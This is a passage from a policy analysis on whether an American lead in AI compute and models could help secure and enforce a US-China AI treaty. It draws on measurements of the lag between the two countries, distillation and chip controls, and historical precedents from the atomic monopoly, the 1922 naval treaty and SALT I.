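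If the chips only report how they are used, a country can leave the treaty whenever it likes by ignoring the rules. Chips that enforce the rules seem to make the treaty more stable. They block forbidden work and accept new instructions only when all or most member countries have signed them, so a government couldn't simply change its mind.

Aarne and Petrie think a treaty under which chips only report would probably be more stable than one that locks them, even though it would be easier to leave. If China secretly found a way around the locks on its chips, the United States could discover this and still be unable to respond until its engineers found a way around the locks on its own. With chips that only report, the United States could restart at once, so China would have less to gain by moving first. In Gan's terms, the locks lengthen the time needed to restart, and at the baseline cost,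 each extra month of restart time shortens the treaty by about four months.

Aarne and Petrie's own model is simpler than Gan's. The treaty is worth 1 to each country, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, a country that breaks the treaty first can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × its chance of winning. That is less than the treaty is worth if its chance of winning is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie expect fast detection to keep that chance close to 50%.

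The result is sensitive to how much governments want to win. If victory is worth 2 instead of 1.5, cheating is worthwhile at any chance above 56%. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that, in the model, defeat by a rival is as bad as destruction by AI. Most governments would prefer defeat, so racing, and therefore cheating, is somewhat more attractive than the model suggests.

Being able to leave a treaty easily doesn't help if a cheat can win before anyone has time to leave. Aarne and Petrie accept that a treaty based only on reporting would be dangerous if a few hours of cheating could be decisive, but in April 2025 they didn't find such a short time frame particularly plausible. In Forethought's figures for a collapse of Plan A in 2040, an intelligence explosion takes less than a day, which is almost exactly that situation. A treaty might therefore start with chips that only report, but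 need locks on the chips later if compute is allowed to keep growing.

In this model, a lead affects the countries' decisions about whether to sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join, but at their baseline values it wouldn't, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08. It would join only if it believed the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if the follower offered it concessions. The follower, with a 20% chance of winning, can expect only 0.27 from a race, so it should be glad to sign.

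In Aarne and Petrie's model the leader is the reluctant party, whereas in Gan's table the follower gained less from cooperating as the leader grew stronger. The models differ because they assume different treaties. Aarne and Petrie assume that both countries get an equal deal, which is worth least to the country that expected to win the race. Gan assumes a treaty that preserves the advantage the leader would have had in a race, which gives the follower more reason to cheat.

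## How large the American lead is and what wears it away

Gan's main example assumes that China is six months behind and would need twelve months to catch up if the United States stopped advancing. Researchers have measured the current gap many times, and most of their estimates fall between four and eight months. They have not measured the catch-up time, because the United States has never stopped.

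### What the measurements compare

To measure the lag, researchers usually take a leading Chinese model, find an American model that performed about as well, and count the months between their releases. The answer depends on which models and tests they choose.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one index. It finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones on this index by 4 to 14 months since 2023. The average is seven months, a figure Finke was still using in July 2026. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, seven and a half months after OpenAI's o3 passed that score. The margin of error on DeepSeek's score is about three points either way, and the best American score rose by roughly a point a month in 2025, so the true lag for that model could be a few months longer or shorter.

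Two government bodies run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures hacking skills, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. In May, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested until then.

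| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models on a broad index, since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | The best open-weight and closed models on the same index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, in five fields | about 8 months |
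| DeepSeek | The same model, on tests that DeepSeek chose | about 2 months |

The last two rows both concern DeepSeek V4 Pro. It matches OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one public mathematics contest, where each scores 96%. But on a private test of translating software into other programming languages, it scores 44% and GPT-5.5 scores 78%. Developers can train a model for tests they have seen, and DeepSeek chose which results to report, whereas CAISI committed to its tests in advance. CAISI's figure therefore seems more reliable than DeepSeek's.

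CAISI's method also shows how much difference eight months can make. It estimates each model's ability from which tasks it solves. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as good. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

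The sources disagree about whether the gap is growing. UK AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its measure China has gained ground. CAISI found that the gap is widening. The Decoder, in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, suspects CAISI of having a political agenda and points to an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis that shows a roughly constant gap.

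Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot, performs "significantly below" the newest frontier models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot claimed in July that the model was comparable to the best American ones. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives overall scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Chris McGuire, quoted by the American foreign policy think tank CFR, interprets this as putting Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

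By November, the best American model had scored 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware. The site also cites Epoch as saying that China lags by six to seven months, and gives a projection that the gap could grow to nine months if American companies stop China from copying their models.

### What public releases leave out

All of these figures rely on models that outsiders can test. American companies often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, though this is the writer's personal estimate.

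The choice of tests may hide part of the gap too. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) quotes UK AISI as finding a larger gap on another test than on its narrow cyber tasks. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks open-weight models can look strong but sometimes cope less well with unfamiliar problems.

Other things make the gap look larger than it is. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that progress is visible only when a company releases a model. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. If one of them is four months behind when it comes out, it will be ten months behind just before its successor arrives. Measuring the lag then would overstate it, because Moonshot's engineers have been improving the successor all that time.

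A secret government project would not appear in these comparisons. That matters little today, because Chinese companies publish their best work to win customers, but a country breaking a treaty would have strong reason not to publish.

### How ChinaTalk gets from seven months to fourteen

ChinaTalk asks how far behind Chinese laboratories would be if they couldn't follow closely behind American ones. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. A laboratory that drafts can train on American models' answers, buy older training data at a fraction of the price, and skip experiments whose outcomes others have already shown.

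ChinaTalk gets its estimate of 13 to 14 months by adding Epoch's lag of seven months to the 6.5 months that the Institute for Progress thinks China gains from distillation. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs.

American laboratories have sixteen times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese ones rent abroad. The past relationship between compute and capabilities suggests that this should give them a 13-month lead. The institute started from that figure and used the little evidence available, such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments, to estimate that distillation cuts the lead in half.

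If the institute is right, China should be 6.5 months behind, which is close to Epoch's measurement. But quite different inputs would fit that measurement almost as well. At Parrack's nine-to-one compute ratio, with each doubling of compute still worth 3.25 months, the lead before copying would be only about 10 months, and copying would have to shorten it by three months instead of 6.5.

Other estimates of distillation's effect are similar on average but vary considerably. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, thinks the gap could almost double without it. The article puts the present gap at three to six months, so that implies a year at most. ChinaTalk suggests a longer gap, because distillation is only one form of drafting. Its total also doesn't seem to include the two months for unreleased models,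 which would bring it to 15 or 16 months. A range of 10 to 16 months is probably a fairer estimate.

If the United States cut China off, China's lag would grow gradually from seven months towards 13 or 14. Chinese laboratories would keep what they had already learned, but new American advances would become harder to copy.

ChinaTalk's figure also gives a rough idea of the catch-up time, although ChinaTalk doesn't use it that way. If Chinese laboratories working entirely alone would be 13 to 14 months behind, they should reach today's American level in that time. Copying has already taken them part of the way, so they should need less. If they advanced as fast as the Americans did before stopping, they would need seven months. The twelve months that Gan borrowed is within this range but near the top. The comparison also assumes that China's chip supply keeps growing as it has, which a treaty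 might prevent.

### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation is a normal technique. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. American companies object when rivals distill American models without permission.

Training on a stronger model's outputs saves the follower a lot of compute. American developers have used up most of the text on the internet and now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This takes more than half of their compute, according to the Hindustan Times, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can train on the successful solutions without spending compute on all the failed attempts. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model, and its score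 on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

Anthropic says that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by hiding their models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, while OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both companies are judging their own defences, but The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the new safeguards helped delay the next flagship model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.

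The effect may not last. ChinaTalk describes Chinese resellers who offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, some of whom also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. And when a customer uses Claude to write software, much of the work happens on the customer's own computer, so the customer can still see each edited file and each test. China has probably copied more in coding than in any other area, and coding is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

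Still, copying alone is unlikely to put China ahead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet, he thought distillation could keep narrowing the gap with rivals but was unlikely to put ByteDance ahead. Another report says he wanted to avoid angering the White House. Epoch AI lists three ways for a laboratory with little compute to keep up: replicating rivals' innovations, training on their models' outputs, and inventing better methods faster than they do. Only the last offers a chance of overtaking them.

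Distillation therefore does more to shrink the American lead before a treaty than to help a country break one. If American laboratories paused but kept selling access to their models, a Chinese laboratory could use those models to approach the American level, but it would have to do its own research to surpass it. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, thinks Chinese laboratories can do such research, because distillation doesn't fully explain their progress and American researchers recognise their innovations as genuine.

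### Theft and chips from abroad

Distillation takes time, whereas theft of a model's weights could erase the lead overnight, as Parrack warned.

In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his April testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) says China now has more reason to try to steal American models. The best models have become useful for hacking, and China couldn't test Anthropic's Mythos without stealing it, because Anthropic hadn't released it publicly at the time. The companies that own such models are often young and have little experience of serious espionage.

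Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't learn how to build the next model. That also takes engineers' practical knowledge, and the Chinese government has used incentives and coercion to bring researchers home. Lohn warns that this knowledge is also becoming easier to steal, because companies are writing down how they work so that AI agents can help, and a hacker can copy the files.

Chips are harder to copy, but companies can smuggle or rent them. Lohn says Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips. Others use American chips without importing them. According to CFR, the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand.

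The tighter American rules on renting chips abroad, in force since 19 November, could slow such companies down. According to one of the Business Times' sources, Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to rented chips abroad entirely. Its next model might then not appear until mid-2027. But Moonshot is already looking for computing power in Europe, and Chan expects the controls to speed up China's own chip industry in the long run. Chinese-made chips had nearly 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023.

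Rented chips would also complicate a treaty. Inspectors who checked every data centre in China would still have missed the ones in Thailand.

### Fewer chips for the same result

A laboratory can do more with the chips it already has. Chan describes Chinese models that activate only part of their network for each piece of text, and others that store numbers less precisely to save memory.

Epoch points out that compute-saving techniques narrow the gap only if they help the laboratory with less compute more than its rivals. That is true while both sides are advancing, but if the leader pauses, every improvement brings the follower closer to catching up, even if the leader knows the same technique.

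Suppose a model takes nine times as much compute as China can devote to it, and the compute needed halves every year, a rate invented for illustration. With no new chips, China could train the model after a little over three years. If its supply of chips also doubled every year, the wait would fall to 19 months. A treaty can limit chips, but it can't easily stop the research that reduces the compute needed.

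### What inspectors learn

Verification can shorten the lead. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that it endangers that country's security. When no inspection can do both, the two sides keep arming even though an agreement would be cheaper. They find this problem in several arms races, including the one during the Cold War.

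Their argument is about weapons, but it applies easily to AI. An inspector who reads a laboratory's code to check that it isn't training a forbidden model may learn how to train one. The leader has more to lose from this, because its methods are better. China worries instead that a list of its data centres would show the United States where to attack.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe checks that reveal less:

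| Check | What it could expose | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | The layout and size of data centres | Physical access, but no new technology |
| Chips report where they are | Possibly only a general location | Better protection against tampering |
| Engineers limit the data that can pass between groups of chips | Little about the work, since nobody reads the code | Small changes to existing technology, and physical access |
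| Inspectors rerun part of the declared work | The code and data, if the computer isn't secure | A data centre that both countries trust |

The third check relies on chips exchanging far more data when they train a model together than when they answer questions. In one version, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to the outside. They can send out text, but they can't efficiently take part in a large training run elsewhere.

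A treaty therefore doesn't have to give away everything the leader knows. But Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they cover need years of development, and that physical access can often substitute for them. A treaty signed soon would have to rely more on people walking through data centres, so it would be more likely to give away some of the lead that was supposed to make it easier to enforce.

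### What a hidden project could do

A Chinese project that broke the treaty in secret would have far fewer chips than China's laboratories have now. Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because several small sites can increasingly work together as one large one. They suggest that even groups of around 5,000 chips might matter. Inspectors would add up the unaccounted-for chip-hours at known data centres and check whether they were enough for a violation.

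CSIS put the leading American training runs at about 100,000 chips. If such a run takes three months, which is an assumption, it uses 300,000 chip-months. This is how long the same work would take on fewer chips:

| Hidden chips | If methods don't improve | If the compute needed halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 15 months | 11 months |
| 5,000 | 5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1,000 | 25 years | 4.2 years |

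Verification that slowed forbidden training a hundredfold (the bottom row) would look almost perfect in the middle column. In the right-hand column, it would gain about four years, less than the five years Plan A's pause is supposed to last. That column assumes the project can adopt each improvement as it appears, which would be easier if legal laboratories kept publishing their research.

The project might not need a full training run either. It could start from an open-weight model or stolen weights and improve them with reinforcement learning. Qian cites an estimate that training after the initial stage, including reinforcement learning, will account for 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024, while the initial stage has fallen from 67% to 7%. A treaty that limited only the initial stage would therefore miss most training. Slow connections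 might not prevent the later training, because reinforcement learning involves generating a lot of ordinary text, which those connections are meant to allow.

### The measure that matters for enforcement

Enforcement depends less on the published lag than on how long a party that cheats would take to reach a capability the other side couldn't tolerate. scaling01 notes that forecasts of catching up are more uncertain than measurements of the lag, because the forecasts depend on assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

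The same seven-month lag is consistent with very different forecasts of how long catching up would take. If China steals the weights, it catches up immediately. If its laboratories work openly while the United States makes no progress, they might need 7 to 14 months. A secret project starting from scratch on 5,000 chips might need two years or more. If the danger is a cyber weapon rather than general superiority, the project might already be close to having one.

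The lag would also become harder to measure once a treaty began, because paused laboratories would have no new models to test. Inspectors could still estimate how many chips were missing, and each government could still check how well it was guarding its weights. The United States could judge its response time better from those two measures than from another comparison of benchmark scores.

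## What past leads achieved before a treaty was signed

No government has yet tried to turn a lead in AI into a signed treaty, but the United States has held similar leads in weapons three times. After the First World War, it could outbuild every other navy. From 1945 to 1949, it alone had the atomic bomb. Around 1970, it was about five years ahead in fitting several independently aimed warheads to one missile. The United States achieved the least in negotiations with its atomic lead, although that lead was the most dramatic of the three.

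### Four years alone with the bomb

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, 49 months before the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. That lead was seven times the average gap that Epoch AI measured between Chinese and American models. Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that the United States also secretly held 97% of the world's known uranium through General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project.

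In September 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told President Truman that the United States couldn't use its lead in atomic weapons to get political reform in Russia, because Moscow would resent the demand so much that reform would become less likely (*Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, 1945). He had heard that the Soviet Union might need four to twenty years to build a bomb, but he thought the exact number mattered much less than whether the Soviets were willing partners by the time they had one.

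Stimson wanted the United States to offer directly, and soon, to stop making bombs and lock away the ones it had if the Soviet Union and Britain accepted matching limits. He warned that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would only make the Soviets work harder to get their own.

In August 1945 Stalin started a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, as the historian David Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Even a prompt and generous American offer of international control might have come too late.

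### What Baruch offered

The formal American offer came nine months after Stimson's memorandum. It began as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which a group including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted for the State Department. The report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread the plants among several countries so that no country would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, the drafters left out enforcement because they didn't want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

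Truman gave the job of presenting the plan to Bernard Baruch, a financier, who put enforcement at the centre. In his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he left the exact stages for governments to settle in a charter, but the order was clear enough:

1. Governments would set up the authority, which would survey the world's uranium and thorium.
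2. The authority would take over dangerous plants and start inspecting the rest, while the United States handed over information and control as each stage required.
3. Once the whole system worked and the penalties were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and share everything it knew about producing atomic energy.

The Soviet Union would therefore have had to reveal its resources early, while the United States kept its bombs until the end. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have withdrawn partway through, having given up very little.

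Baruch listed five offences that would bring swift punishment, including possessing a bomb, separating bomb material and seizing one of the authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto a penalty, so a guilty one could block its own punishment. Baruch wanted to remove that veto for atomic violations.

He justified this by estimating how much time there would be to respond if another country set out to build a bomb. Starting from scratch, it would need several years. But after the authority had put plants in several countries, a country that seized one might need only 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. So the treaty would have cut the time available to respond just as the United States gave up its bombs.

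Baruch's partial remedy was to make the authority the world leader in atomic research, so that its inspectors would be ahead of the countries they inspected and could recognise misuse. He also thought that giving the authority a monopoly on dangerous work would simplify detection, because the mere existence of any other such plant would be a violation.

The punishment clause was probably less important than the dispute over it suggests. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that if the agreement broke down, the only real sanction was the threat of war, which the veto couldn't prevent. Still, giving up the veto would have formally subjected the Soviet Union to the decisions of a body in which the United States had more friends.

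### What Stalin wanted first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the same steps in roughly the opposite order. Every country would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy any it had within three months. Two committees under the Security Council would then organise the exchange of information and supervise compliance. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

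Only the United States had atomic weapons to destroy, and under Gromyko's terms it would have lost them within months and then relied on inspections that nobody had designed. Truman refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that others couldn't arm, as quoted in American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. The Soviets answered that negotiations couldn't be fair while the Americans could use their monopoly to coerce everyone else, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

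Soviet cables from that autumn show some movement on inspections. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the delegation, complained in October that his government seemed to oppose verification itself. In November Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. But Holloway doubts that Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. He also wanted to stop the Americans from gaining politically from their monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding counter-proposal helped with that whether or not anyone accepted it.

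In December 1946 ten members of the Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In practice the plan could not go ahead without Soviet support, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Historians disagree about how serious the American offer was. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch may have hardened the plan to protect the United States if the Soviets reneged, to preserve a role for private industry, or to make the proposal look like his own. They also cite Shane Maddock, who describes the offer as a propaganda ploy from the start. They think the Truman administration had lost hope by mid-1946 and was negotiating for show, as were the Soviets. In their view, the talks had too many problems for any one of them to explain the failure.

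Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman wouldn't give up his. This recollection is self-serving, since it makes Gromyko's own failure seem inevitable, but it fits the date of the Soviet crash programme. If he was right, a gentler plan would have failed too, and the main effect of the American monopoly was to convince Stalin that he needed a bomb before he could negotiate.

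### How long the Americans thought they had

Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb ranged from two years to never. This is how some of them compare with the time that was actually left:

| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Stimson's advisers, September 1945 | 4 to 20 years | 4 years |
| Groves, to the Senate, November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | 3 years 9 months |
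| The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, 1946 | 5 years | about 3 years |
| CIA, October 1946 | roughly 3 to 7 years | 2 years 10 months |
| CIA, July 1948 | most probably 5 years | 14 months |
| CIA, 24 August 1949 | most probably almost 4 years | 5 days |

Steury (2005) observes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb became less accurate as they became more precise. Analysts began with a range of 1950 to 1953 and gradually persuaded themselves that the later end was right.

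Gordin noticed that people with more access to secrets tended to make worse forecasts of when the Soviets would have a bomb. Groves knew how hard it had been to build the factories and how little uranium was left for anyone else. He was right that uranium and industry would be the Soviets' main obstacles, but he didn't anticipate how ruthlessly Stalin would divert resources from a ruined economy to overcome them. He also seems to have ignored what Soviet spies had taken from his project. "Five years" was also a comfortable answer, and people kept giving it each year, so the predicted date never got any closer.

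The CIA had good evidence that its estimate was wrong. In January 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal, and the shipments implied that the Soviets could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium a month. Analysts calculated that known Soviet uranium reserves couldn't support a programme of that size, so they discounted the calcium evidence. Steury says the Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence didn't know about.

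Inspectors tracking AI chips could make the same mistake. The AI Futures Project hopes they would find 98.5% of China's chips. If they believed they had, they might explain away an unusual electricity bill instead of looking for more chips.

### Why the monopoly compelled nothing

When the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its ability to dictate terms was limited by how few it had. Zaidi and Dafoe put the stockpile at fewer than 20 in 1947, and later declassified figures show nine in mid-1946. Bombers would also have had to get them to their targets.

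The Soviet Union could threaten continental Europe in return. In a letter to Truman reproduced as *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (1946), Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace wrote that an American attack might destroy the main Russian cities, but the Red Army would immediately occupy continental Europe. He thought the United States would then have to bomb its own allies' cities or accept the occupation. He also thought Americans would never permit an unprovoked attack unless they were living under a dictatorship.

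Milder pressure had also failed. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, initially took a hard line and expected the bomb to give him leverage in talks with the Soviets. He switched to supporting international control in late 1945 after finding that the bomb gave him none.

Overconfidence may have contributed. Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. A president who expects to keep a monopoly for decades has little reason to make concessions for an agreement now. American factories kept making bombs while the diplomats argued, and the stockpile passed 100 in 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

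### Battleships that nobody had finished

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best evidence that a lead can help get a treaty signed. Its main limit was on capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), and Britain still had more of those at sea than the United States.

The American advantage was in ships still under construction. Congress had authorised sixteen new capital ships in 1916, but only one was in service when the Washington Naval Conference opened in November 1921. The other fifteen would have given the United States the most powerful modern fleet in the world within a few years. Britain was deep in debt, much of it to the United States, and could hardly afford a shipbuilding race. Japan also had an ambitious programme, but its navy was already taking about a third of the national budget.

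Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference by offering to scrap all fifteen of the United States' unfinished ships, on which it had spent more than $330 million, and fifteen older ones. He then named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return, which brought the total to 66. Under his proposal, none of the three countries would start a new capital ship for ten years, apart from agreed exceptions.

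The final treaty allowed the United States and Britain to keep 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, or 60% as much. France and Italy accepted 175,000 each. The delegates adjusted Hughes's list during the negotiations. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that schoolchildren had helped to pay for, so the Americans finished two more of their own and the British built two.

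The ratio of Japanese to American strength depended on how the unfinished ships were counted. American experts counted each one in proportion to how much of it was built, which put Japan at about 60% of American strength. Japanese experts preferred to count only finished ships, which gave Japan a higher percentage.

Japan's navy wanted 70% of the American tonnage. Its planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be 50% larger than the defender's. Japan should therefore be safe at 70%, when the American fleet would be only 43% larger than its own, but not at 60%, when the American fleet would be 67% larger.

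Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the delegation, accepted 60% anyway. According to Sadao Asada's *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006), which draws on Japanese naval archives, he reasoned that Japan could borrow enough money for a modern war only from the United States, the country it would be fighting. Without a treaty, the Americans could also build enough ships to push Japan's ratio far below 60%. Katō's chief naval adviser, Katō Kanji, never accepted the ratio and spent much of the next decade campaigning against it.

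In return for Japan accepting the 60% limit, the United States promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain made a similar promise about Hong Kong. An American fleet would have to fight near Japan without a good base nearby, so Japan could defend itself with a smaller fleet than it would otherwise have needed.

American codebreakers, led by Herbert Yardley, were also secretly reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and learned that Tokyo would settle for 60% if it had to. Hughes could therefore hold out with little fear that Japan would leave. This makes it harder to tell how much the shipyards contributed to the result, though codebreaking can only reveal a concession that the other side is already willing to make.

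### A threat that Congress might not have paid for

Roger Dingman argues in *Power in the Pacific* (1976) that politicians in all three countries wanted limits for domestic reasons, and that voters and budgets explain the treaty better than the naval balance does. He disputes the view that American industrial strength forced the other countries to negotiate.

Congress was certainly tired of paying. Senator William Borah had led a popular campaign for naval cuts, and many people doubted that Congress would pay to finish all fifteen ships. Hughes therefore had reason to think the American lead would shrink if he waited. The Navy's General Board wanted to keep building, but he gave up the ships while other governments still had to take them seriously.

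Dingman's argument is partly compatible with the usual account. Katō Tomosaburō had to plan for what the United States could build, and he couldn't safely assume that Congress would stay frugal if the talks failed. A Japanese walkout might have persuaded Congress to give the American navy the money it wanted.

After 1922 the threat became less convincing. The treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers and smaller ships, and Japan built many of them while Congress paid for relatively few. At the London conference of 1930, Japan secured about 70% of American tonnage in these smaller classes overall, and equality in submarines. According to a commonly cited estimate, the United States had built about 65% of the fleet the treaties allowed it by the early 1930s, and Japan about 95%. On those figures, Japan's strength was close to 88% of America's, although the treaties allowed it a much smaller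 share.

On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. America's failure to build up to those limits can't fully explain Japan's decision, because Congress had authorised that building in March 1934 with the Vinson-Trammell Act. If the United States did so, Japan's relative strength would fall back towards the ratios it had signed, which Katō Kanji and his allies had always considered humiliating.

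The American lead in shipbuilding secured limits on battleships that lasted almost fifteen years. The Japanese navy never accepted those limits as fair, and the agreement held best while the United States kept its navy smaller than the agreement allowed.

### Several warheads on one missile

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in the number of long-range missiles. But the United States was ahead in a new technology, multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. The United States first tested MIRVs in August 1968 and began deploying them in June 1970. The Soviet Union did neither until after the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) had ended.

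In April 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on producing and deploying them, with no inspectors and no limit on tests.

Each proposal favored the country that made it. The Americans had already run tests, so under their terms they could have kept what they had learned and even stored finished warheads, while the Soviets could never have found out whether their own warheads worked. Under the Soviet terms, the Americans would have had to stop production while Soviet engineers went on testing until they caught up. Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American delegation and later wrote a history of the period, thought that neither government had seriously tried to find terms the other could accept.

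Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, had favoured a broad freeze on strategic weapons. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend further deployment, but President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, went ahead with it two months later.

American leaders had several reasons for not banning MIRVs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted them to overwhelm any Soviet missile defences and to cover more targets. A ban on deployment would also have been hard to check, because satellites could be used to count missile silos but couldn't show how many warheads were under each nose cone. Finally, MIRVs helped Nixon defend the rest of the agreement at home. The interim agreement of May 1972 allowed the Soviet Union up to 2,358 missile launchers and the United States up to 1,710, but he could tell critics that the Americans still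 had about twice as many warheads.

The United States' lead in MIRVs helped it to sign limits on another technology. But the agreement did not limit MIRVs themselves, and the United States soon lost its lead in them.

The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973 and was deploying them by about 1975, both roughly five years after the United States. Its missiles were larger, so it could put more warheads on each. The American Minuteman III carried three, while the biggest Soviet missile, the SS-18, could carry ten. The Soviet Union eventually deployed 308 SS-18s, which could deliver 3,080 warheads, or nearly three for each of the 1,054 American land-based missiles. By the late 1970s American strategists were warning that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of those missiles in their silos.

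### How participants judged it

Kissinger told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had considered "the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. In his memoirs he was less apologetic and stressed that the Soviets had shown no interest in a verifiable ban. William Hyland, who had worked for him on the National Security Council, came to see the failure to stop MIRVs as the key decision in the history of SALT, and one that damaged American security.

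John Maurer argues instead in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), which draws on declassified records of the Nixon administration, that Nixon's officials used the talks to slow the Soviet Union where it was building fastest and to move the competition into areas where American technology was better. If that was the aim, they left MIRVs out deliberately.

Maurer's interpretation helps explain the choice but doesn't justify it in this case. The Soviets matched the technology in only about five years, and their bigger missiles then let them gain more from it on land. The Americans kept other advantages, especially in submarines and accuracy, so the decision looks worse if one counts only warheads in silos.

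A ban may also have been unachievable. It would have required the Soviet Union to accept permanent inferiority in a weapon it hadn't yet tested, and Soviet negotiators showed no sign of doing so. The United States could have offered to forgo deployment and accept a test ban that it would monitor from outside the Soviet Union, without inspectors. Nixon never made that offer, so nobody knows whether Moscow would have agreed.

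### When a lead bought a signature

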